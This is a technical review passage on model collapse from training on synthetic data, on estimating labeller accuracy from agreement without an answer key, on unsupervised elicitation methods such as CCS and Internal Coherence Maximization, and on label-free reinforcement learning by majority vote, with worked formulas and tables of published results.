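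A model that generated pictures of faces did less well, as its error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Details such as glasses disappeared from the faces it generated. It had stopped sampling glasses but had not lost them altogether, since it could still reproduce them accurately when reconstructing a photograph that contained them.

### Three ways to handle the data

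A practical problem with accumulation is that the training set keeps growing. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement and full accumulation with a new third workflow, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with n points per generation, they prove that the expected variance under accumulation settles at

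sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

of its original value. With n = 100 this is 98.4%, whereas replacement takes the variance to zero. The remaining 1.6% is the expected squared error of the mean, in units of the original variance. The first model's error was 1%, so the loop has again multiplied the error by about π²/6.

Results were similar for kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and sums them, on four artificial datasets. Replacement steadily worsened the fit to new real data. Accumulation kept the fit fairly stable and sometimes improved it, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. With the simplest choice of bump width, the error can still grow without limit under accumulation, but very slowly. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples.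 The loss again rose under replacement and stayed low under accumulation.

The fixed training budget gave intermediate results. Its losses were higher than with full accumulation, but they usually levelled off, both in these three settings and in linear regression and TinyStories pretraining. Based on the regression argument, this may be because a fixed-size sample adds noise to each model, but that model's output still makes up a shrinking share of the data that later models sample from.

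Both the number of real examples and their share of the training data affected test loss when Kazdan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B once on each of many mixtures of real and synthetic data. The number alone accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss and the share alone for 34%. Adding roughly a thousand synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. Above that number, synthetic examples nearly always hurt, and some purely real datasets beat mixtures containing ten times as many real examples. The experiment measured the value of each mixture in a single round of training, so it doesn't show what happens over the repeated rounds of a loop.

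### The anchor is examples, not answers

In the regression, the first batch of data includes measured outcomes, which are a kind of label. In the other cases, the real data are numbers drawn from a curve, pictures, or text from outside the loop, and nobody has to mark any of them as correct.

"Truth" in these results therefore means the distribution that the real data came from. Real data can stop a loop from drifting away from that distribution, but they don't correct the errors in it. If 30% of the people who mention Australia's capital call it Sydney, a loop that reproduces human writing perfectly will also call it Sydney 30% of the time.

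### Adding fresh real data in every generation

In the regression, accumulation alone never makes later models better than the first. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a more general limit for convex losses, which include squared error. If the learner knows how the synthetic data were generated, then for any estimate made from them, some estimate made from the original real data does at least as well on average. Getting past this limit requires fresh real data. A given training method can still improve as synthetic data accumulate, as happened with the small language models and some of the density estimates, because the estimate from real data that does at least as well may need a different method.

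Bakshi and Chakraborty work out how much for a simple next-word model. In a given context, the learner sets each word's probability to its observed frequency, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Each generation discards the old sample and draws n new words. Every word is real with probability α and otherwise comes from the current model. If Rₜ is the expected squared error of the probabilities at generation t, and R₀ is that of the first model, then

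Rₜ = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² Rₜ₋₁.

The first term is new sampling noise. The second is inherited error, which the real words dilute. Setting Rₜ equal to Rₜ₋₁ shows where the loop settles:

R₀ / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²].

| Fresh real share, n = 1,000 | Final error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 0% | 1,000 |

If the samples also grow without limit, any constant share of real data brings the error down to zero, which makes the estimate consistent. The share can even fall to zero if it falls slowly enough and the samples grow quickly enough. For example, a share of 1/t is enough when generation t has t² words. That generation then has t fresh real words, so the amount of real data keeps growing as its share shrinks.

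Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied whether iterated maximum likelihood stays consistent when data accumulate but no new real data arrive. Barzilai and Shamir's guarantee holds for a limited number of generations, which depends on the sample size, according to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026). Turgeman and Tirer find the exact condition for a loop that accumulates data and also receives fresh real points.

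They assume that the real data are Gaussian. In each round the learner adds a batch in which each point is either real or drawn from the current fitted curve, and it refits the mean and covariance to the whole pool by the standard formulas, without knowing which points are which. A new batch depends on the past only through the current fit. Let aₜ be the expected fraction of the whole pool that consists of real points added in round t. On average, the round multiplies the gap between the fitted mean and the true one by 1 − aₜ. A product of such factors goes to zero exactly when the sum

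a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

grows without limit. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean, the covariance and the whole fitted curve converge on the truth if this sum is infinite, and that none of them does otherwise.

If every batch is the same size, aₜ is roughly the real share of the batch divided by t. Any constant share passes the test, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. A share that falls like 1/log t also passes, but one that falls like 1/√t fails, and the error then levels off above zero.

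A loop that passes the test may still improve too slowly to be useful in practice. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it falls more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. In an example that starts from 20 real points and adds ten per round, the error at 90% synthetic rises by a quarter before it starts to fall.

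### One outside example per generation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that even a replacement loop may need very little outside data to avoid complete collapse. They study exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes coin flips, Gaussians and many models from physics. In these distributions, a few averages of the data contain everything the learner needs. Each generation trains on a large number M of examples from the current model plus m from outside. In some of these models, a single outside example per generation is enough to prevent collapse, however large M is.

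The example of a coin shows why M cancels out. In each generation, sampling noise adds variance of about p(1 − p)/M to the coin's estimated bias p, while the m real flips close about m/M of the gap between p and the real coin's bias. For a fixed m, both effects are proportional to 1/M, so the balance between them depends only on m.

The same example shows how weak the protection is. Suppose the real coin is fair and each generation includes one real flip. By Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, the loop's bias ends up equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It never sticks at heads or tails, but you can learn almost nothing about the real coin from any single model in the chain. To keep the standard deviation around one half to about five percentage points, each generation needs about 50 real flips, no matter how many the loop generates for itself. Each model is then about as accurate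 as an estimate from 100 real flips.

The outside examples have to arrive in every generation, and whether one per generation is enough depends on the model. A prior can sometimes prevent collapse too, though the loop then settles around the prior. For a Poisson distribution, the standard model of random counts, the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues tried did not prevent collapse, while a little outside data did. They also point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than this kind of theory allows for.

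*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies groups of models that train on one another's output, in linear regression and in a broader class of estimators. In these groups, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its sources lead back to something stable, such as real data or a model that no longer changes. But a model that learns from both a stable source and a model that trains only on itself still collapses, because the second source's errors keep growing.

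### When the generator has a bias

These results deal mostly with sampling noise. A generator with a bias of its own is harder to correct.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues proved the best-known pessimistic result, which is for regression. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, training data that is as little as 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The effect tends to worsen with model size up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

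A simple average shows how so little synthetic data could matter. Suppose that a learner estimates a number from N observations with noise of variance σ², and that a share ε of them are synthetic and too high by a fixed amount b. The squared error is about

σ²/N + ε²b².

More data reduces the first term but not the second. If ε is 0.1% and b equals σ, the two terms are equal at a million observations, and adding data beyond that helps little. The model can still be very accurate, because the second term is only a millionth of σ².

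In this example b never changes. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the generator is refitted in every round, so its error also shrinks and there is no permanent floor. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about whether the synthetic data improve.

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) analyse a loop with a bias that retraining does not remove. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers usually stop just before the last step because the calculation becomes unstable there, so a little noise remains. The next generation learns from these slightly noisy images and adds more noise.

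Khelifa and colleagues mix a share α of fresh real data into every generation and assume perfect learning, along with some smoothness conditions on the data. They prove that the loop converges to a single distribution: a mixture of ever more blurred copies of the real one, with the more blurred copies having less weight. To see the effect, take some feature of the data's shape that one generation multiplies by r. If the loop finally keeps a fraction x of the feature, then x must satisfy

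x = r[α + (1 − α)x], which gives x = αr / [1 − (1 − α)r].

If one generation keeps 90% of a feature, the loop keeps 82% of it when half the data are fresh, 47% when a tenth are, and 8% when a hundredth are. One generation keeps less of fine detail, so the loop loses more of it. Even when all the data are real, one generation's blurring remains. This bias disappears only if developers also stop closer to the last step with each generation.

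It is less clear how much this matters for actual image generators. Khelifa and colleagues ran eight generations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the images lost fine detail, most of all with little fresh data. But they attribute that loss to imperfect learning, not to early stopping, which by itself adds graininess. Turgeman and Tirer ran a diffusion loop on the same photographs. With any fresh real data in the mix, image quality stayed better than at the start, but it eventually stopped improving when the synthetic share was large. Their Gaussian theory predicts continued improvement, and a bias of this general kind could explain why the improvement stopped.

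### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers and applied all eight to the same linear regression.

| What "collapse" means | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| Error rises at all compared with real data | yes | yes |
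| Error grows without limit | yes | no |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | no | no |
| Extra data help less than real data would | yes | yes |
| The model loses or blends whole categories | no | no |
| Rare content disappears | no | no |
| The model produces things that no real source would | no | no |

Accumulation counts as collapse under two definitions and as safe under six. Four of those six are weak tests here because this regression never generates new inputs and keeps the noise level fixed, so it has little variety or rare content to lose. Schaeffer and colleagues note that researchers had not yet connected these other kinds of collapse to how data accumulate. The π²/6 bound applies to average error, and the vanishing glasses suggest that rare content can fade while average error stays bounded.

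Researchers have disagreed even about how to read a single graph. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* describes a face generator trained on real pictures plus its own accumulating output. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The paper concludes that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse, since the first paper counted any increase in error and Gerstgrasser's group counted only an increase without limit.

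They forecast that future models will not fail catastrophically, that some rare content will be lost, and that the returns to extra data may change. Schaeffer is also an author of both accumulation papers, so the assessment is not independent, but readers can check the table line by line. The table leaves open whether a generator's errors average out or point the same way, which is an empirical question that a choice of definition can't answer.

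### How much new text is machine-written

For a developer who trains on the web, the most important number in these results is the synthetic share of newly collected text, especially whether it is above or below half. That share is hard to measure because, as Turgeman and Tirer note, reliably detecting generated content is still an open problem. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite a 2024 estimate of 5% for Wikipedia. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in early 2024 that ChatGPT's output was about a thousandth of all the words people produce in a day. Much of that output never reaches a public page, however.

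The Wikipedia figure is the more useful of the two, and at 5% the Gaussian theory would predict almost no harm. But the figure is two years old and describes one closely edited site, so it is at best a weak guide to new web text in late 2026, where the share could be much higher. Whatever the share is, developers have some protection because the leading laboratories collected large archives of text before language models were widely used.

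## When agreement between labels can reveal the truth

Real examples keep a training loop close to what people write, including their mistakes. A developer without an answer key can try to separate right answers from mistakes by looking at how often different labellers agree. Under some conditions, this is enough to work out how accurate each labeller is.

### Three labellers and no answer key

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this with groups of three labellers, which can be people, simple rules or models. Suppose each item's true label Y is +1 or −1, equally often, and labeller i gives the label λᵢ, also +1 or −1. Let aᵢ = 2 × (labeller i's accuracy) − 1, so a perfect labeller has aᵢ = 1 and one that guesses at random has aᵢ = 0. Then aᵢ is also the average of λᵢY, since that product is +1 when the label is right and −1 when it is wrong.

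Nobody can calculate λᵢY without knowing Y. But Y² is always 1, so the product of two labellers' labels is

λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y),

and anyone can average the left side over many items. If the two labellers make their mistakes independently, that average, c₁₂, equals a₁a₂. Three labellers give three such equations, and solving them gives

a₁ = √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃),

with matching formulas for a₂ and a₃.

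Three labellers with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% have a values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the observed averages are c₁₂ = 0.24, c₁₃ = 0.12 and c₂₃ = 0.08. The formula gives a₁ = √0.36 = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%, and it recovers the other two accuracies as well. With these accuracies, the best rule is to follow labeller 1 even when the other two disagree with it, which is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a majority vote.

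The equations do not determine whether the labellers are better or worse than chance. If every labeller were wrong as often as these are right, all the a values would change sign and every product would stay the same. Labellers with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% therefore agree exactly as often as labellers with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that labellers are better than chance on average. That assumption comes from outside the labels, and more unlabelled data cannot replace it.

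The method also needs a fair amount of data when labellers are weak. With 1,000 items, the estimate of labeller 1's accuracy is typically off by about seven percentage points, and with 100,000 by less than one. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the method to classes of unequal size, provided that the proportions are known.

### Labellers that share mistakes

Now suppose that labellers 2 and 3 get some of their mistakes from the same source. Their accuracies are still 70% and 60%, but they are both wrong on 22.5% of items instead of 12%, and both right more often too. This raises c₂₃ from 0.08 to 0.5. Labeller 1 still errs independently, so the other two averages do not change.

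| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 75% |

A developer who trusted the last column would follow labeller 2 and get 70% of the labels right instead of 80%. More items would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The developer could not detect the error from the votes alone, because three independent labellers with the accuracies in the last column would produce the same agreement rates.

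A fourth labeller provides a partial check on whether the labellers err independently. If they do, c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must be equal. With an independent fourth labeller who is right 75% of the time, the first two products are each 0.024 and the last is 0.15, so some pair must share errors. But the votes fit two explanations equally well. Either labellers 2 and 3 share errors, or labellers 1 and 4 do and labeller 2 is perfect. Deciding between them requires a fifth independent labeller, and works only if no more than one pair shares errors.

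*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) gives a general method for finding such dependencies between labellers from their votes alone. The method provably finds the exact pattern if there are enough items. When all dependencies are between pairs, the number of items needed grows only slightly faster than the number of labellers. The proof assumes that the method can represent the true pattern and that the votes carry enough information about the hidden labels.

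A developer who ignores dependencies between labellers can get completely wrong accuracy estimates. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes software for combining imperfect labels, gives an example with ten labellers. Five are independent and 99% accurate. The other five always vote identically and are right half the time. A standard fit that assumes independence rates the identical five at 100% and the good five at 50%, because it selects the description of the votes that needs the fewest bits. Treating the identical votes as the truth takes six bits per item, one for the truth and five for the good labellers, who then look like coin flips. Using the correct accuracies takes about 6.4 bits, because the independence assumption makes the identical votes count as five separate coin flips, and the good labellers' occasional mistakes add about 0.4 bits.

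A closed loop is especially prone to this problem because one model supplies all the labels, through repeated samples or different prompts, so a misconception in its weights affects many of them together. Agreement then partly measures how consistently the model repeats the resulting error, whether developers use agreement to estimate accuracy or to reward the model.

### Why a student can beat its pseudo-labels

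Training can correct even a single labeller's mistakes if they are scattered among similar inputs. In 2021, a group led by Colin Wei gave guarantees for training on pseudo-labels (cited in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The guarantees assume a condition called expansion, which roughly means that any small set of inputs within a class has many close neighbours outside the set. If neighbours nearly always share a true class, a small set of wrongly labelled inputs will have many correctly labelled neighbours. A student model that has to treat neighbours alike can't fit both the wrong labels and the correct ones, and fitting the larger group corrects the mistakes.

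Suppose each question appears in ten paraphrases and 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, at random. A student that gives the majority answer to all ten versions is wrong on about 2% of questions. If instead all ten paraphrases have the same wrong label for 20% of the questions, the student is still wrong on 20%. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably say so however the question is worded.

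### Truth is not the only consistent pattern

Language models may already represent the truth of a statement internally, which would give a developer another place to look for hidden labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for this called Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's internal activations and gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

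(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages answering 50% to everything. The paper's premise is that truth satisfies such rules and that few other features inside a model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the premise is wrong for this formula. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then exactly zero, so this probe scores as well as a perfect truth detector. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them.

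Unsupervised training often finds a feature other than the intended one. In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then looked for the reviews' sentiment in the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Unsupervised methods had identified sentiment well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Two standard clustering methods picked out the random word instead, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search (CCS), some of them perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the methods learned to predict that opinion. The model's activations still contained the sentiment, but less prominently.

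The identical labellers in the Snorkel example cause the same kind of failure. Satisfying a consistency rule doesn't show whether the strongest pattern in the data is the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have this problem too, especially in separating a model's knowledge from what some character would say.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept the objection and add a stronger requirement. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a pretrained model labels a set of claims true or false. Each label should be easy for the model to predict from all the others. If D is the set of labelled claims, its mutual predictability is

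P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other claims and labels into the prompt and read off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ.

Marking every claim true would make the labels very predictable, so ICM also counts contradictions, I(D). Labels contradict each other if they mark two different answers to the same sum as correct, or rate response A both better and worse than response B. The overall score is αP(D) − I(D), where α sets the weight on predictability, P(D), and usually starts at 50.

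Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks a claim, favouring those that could contradict claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
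4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. A fall of 10 has a 37% chance at the start and less than 0.1% after a thousand steps.

The search can revisit claims it has already labelled and undo early mistakes. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. The three-labeller equations could not have corrected a complete reversal, but here the labels are words whose meanings the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims, including "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its opposite. Reversing all four labels breaks no consistency rule, but a model that has learned what "harmless" means assigns the reversed set a lower probability.

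They tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with four tasks: judging whether solutions to school math problems are correct (GSM8K), whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote. They included the last task to test whether labels could bring out an ability that people lack. The table shows accuracy on test questions after training on each kind of label, with CCS for comparison.

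| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person per pair) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have hidden much of what the model could do. ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to correct ones. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task.

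In a larger test, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model, which scores replies, on them for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the work, which Anthropic published, a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained this way won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. Another production reward model judged the assistants in both cases, so these comparisons measure agreement with that model's standards.

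Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They paired poems so that exactly one of each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the model or the poems indicated this preference, so ICM would have needed outside information to find it.

Mutual predictability answers part of Farquhar's objection. A model can't predict an arbitrary split of the claims from examples, so such a split gets a low score. But this doesn't rule out false patterns that the model could easily learn from examples, such as labelling claims that end in "Banana" as true.

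### Simpler methods and a leak

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's developers, tested which parts of the method matter. A few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the kind of task. A simple loop that fed the model's predictions back as examples and removed contradictions closed 83 to 100% of the gap. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore does not depend on ICM's compute-intensive search.

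They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asked for the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg shared a correct label, so a model that was sure one of them was false had to mark all four false. The 90.9% result is therefore not fully label-free. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which probably made the untrained model look worse than it was.

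Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, using settings they had confirmed with ICM's developers. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A user without correct labels to check against would not know when to stop the search.

The simple methods also fell behind on larger datasets. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels added roughly ten percentage points of accuracy. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50 to 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. In their explanation, a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while the other methods only bring out what it already knows.

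### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

Qiu and colleagues propose a theory of why such methods work. Consider an answer sheet with one answer to each of many questions. Its coherence is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole sheet, adding one answer at a time:

χ = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + …

ICM's score is similar, but each answer depends on all the others instead of just the earlier ones. A coherent sheet also has a short description, since a code based on the model's probabilities encodes it in about −χ bits. Maximising coherence therefore resembles a standard defence against overfitting, preferring simple explanations.

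To illustrate coherence, they use two questions, about which sauce a person has on burgers and which on fries. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both and nobody else has it on either. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and another sauce on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and another sauce on fries. Mustard and ketchup are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%. But mayonnaise on both has probability 30%, against 17.5% for mustard with ketchup, so it is the most coherent sheet.

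The example also shows a limit of the theory. The most coherent sheet is the most likely to be entirely right, but it may not get the most answers right on average. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the expected share of matching answers, and on that measure answering mayonnaise twice scores 30%, while answering mustard and ketchup scores 35%.

Their theorems concern learning with some correct labels. If a person checks N randomly chosen answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on those answers differs from the accuracy on the full sheet by at most

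√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

A sheet that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs about 100,000 checked answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a difference of at most ten percentage points. The formula gives no guarantee without any checked answers.

A further theorem shows that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when coherence is measured with the model closest to the distribution that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues take a pretrained model to be the best available choice because it was trained on the largest sample, but that sample includes people's shared mistakes. They acknowledge that the best lower bound need not go with the best accuracy. They have not compared coherence with rival methods, and they only conjecture that it can replace the missing labels.

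They argue that a false but coherent belief system, such as a conspiracy theory, is unlikely to win because pretraining already makes most such systems improbable. But they add that the process may still settle on a false answer sheet if the true one isn't more coherent than a typical one drawn from the model. A developer without labels can't check this condition directly.

One small experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Repeatedly resampling some of the answers, with others in the prompt as examples, raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Each run's accuracy peaked usually about halfway through, at 45.9% on average, but identifying the peak required the correct answers. The model's published score on this kind of problem is 44.4% with different prompting, so the gain may largely be a return to its normal ability. To prevent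 collapse, the researchers had to draw half of the new answers without the evolving examples in the prompt.

Another test supports the link between agreement and truth more directly. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A much smaller model assigned higher probability to the misleading solutions when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions gained more probability when it scored each group together, presumably because false steps in different solutions are less consistent with each other.

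Coherence rewarded similarity in style, however, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds of resampling. The scientific answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones, until they described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". As the answers became more alike, they became easier to predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues say they chose the set-up where this effect was clearest.

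### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

The standard tests are easy for these methods because true and false claims are about equally common, every claim has a definite answer, and no other pattern is more obvious than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages. They included a loop that feeds predictions back as examples, which earlier work had found to produce labels similar in accuracy to ICM's, but they did not run ICM itself.

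When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and an odd verb tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think the damage depends on how salient the distraction is to the model. When they asked for political statements to be labelled for factual accuracy, nearly every method, including the feedback loop, gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Most methods also picked out toxic news comments when asked for sexually explicit ones, but the loop did not.

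Unbalanced data also caused problems. The methods had to separate safe from malicious computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. Their score was how often they ranked a random safe command above a random malicious one, with 0.5 as chance. No method that trained on the unbalanced data scored above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task scored 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller. When the data mixed mathematics with political value judgements, the methods were about equally confident on both.

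These results make it risky to infer success on hard questions from success on school mathematics. People most need label-free methods for questions they can't check, where a failure would go unnoticed.

A few outside labels may help a lot. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to predicting how people in a given country answer survey questions. For the three countries where ICM had done worst, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the researchers added four human labels each, on the questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose for all three, and for Nigeria it rose by more than thirty percentage points from about 50%. Some improvement was likely by chance because these were the worst cases, but choosing the least confident questions also worked better than choosing questions at random. The new labellings were more accurate but less coherent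 than the ones ICM had preferred.

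## Training a model to agree with its own majority answer

An easy way to get several labels for a question is to ask one model several times. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this as a way to answer questions without any training. The model writes several lines of reasoning, and the user takes the most common final answer. On all four language models in the paper, voting beat the usual single line of reasoning by a wide margin.

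A user who relies on a wrong vote gets one wrong answer. A wrong vote can do more damage as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. In label-free reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the model's own outputs. With majority voting, each round has four steps:

1. Sample K answers to a question from the current model.
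2. Find the most frequent answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model and start again.

Each vote therefore changes the model that produces the next one.

### The average push on one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p. Let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the logit of p, which increases with p. Rewarding a sample of A raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and rewarding a sample of B lowers it in proportion to p. If every sample earned a reward, the average change in z would be p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, as when a model trains on all its own samples.

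Voting upsets the balance because samples of the more popular answer are more likely to win. The average push on z becomes

F = p(1 − p) × [P(A wins, given that one sample is A) − P(B wins, given that one sample is B)].

With K = 3, a sample of A loses only if both other samples are B, so it wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A sample of B wins with probability 1 − p². The difference is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, and therefore

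F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at p = 1/2, positive above it and negative below it, so the model becomes more certain of whichever answer is already ahead, whether or not that answer is correct. At exactly 1/2, the first chance imbalance in the samples decides the direction. The push is strongest when the leading answer has about 79% of the probability, and it fades as the model becomes certain.

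Ding (2026) derives this formula in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* and checks whether common refinements change it. Subtracting the group's average reward from each reward multiplies F by 2/3. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the two steps together multiply F by √2. With three samples, these choices change the speed of the process but not its direction.

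When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the correct one can win with less than half of the samples. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a rule similar to majority voting, in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. In the simplest version of the equations, the logit of answer i minus the logit of answer j changes at the rate pᵢ − pⱼ. The more probable answer's lead therefore keeps growing, and the ranking never changes. A correct answer that starts at 30% wins if seven wrong answers have 10% each, but loses if a single wrong answer has 35%.

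These are averages, and the result of a vote among a few samples can differ from them. If the correct answer has 40% of the probability and one wrong answer has 60%, the correct answer wins 35% of votes among three samples and about 5% of votes among 64. Over a run of small votes, chance can therefore push the correct answer's probability above one half, or below it if it started above.

### From one step to certainty

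Developers often add a penalty to stop the model from moving too far from a reference model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × (distance from the reference model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed and the step is fully optimised, every answer's probability is its reference value multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. A majority answer with probability p therefore moves to

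p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

At β = 1, a correct answer that starts at probability 0.6 rises to 0.80. If it starts at 0.4, training reinforces the wrong answer instead, and the correct one falls to 0.20. The table continues both cases, using the current model as the reference at each step and assuming enough samples that the more probable answer always wins the majority vote.

| Fully optimised steps | Correct answer starts ahead | Correct answer starts behind |
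|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

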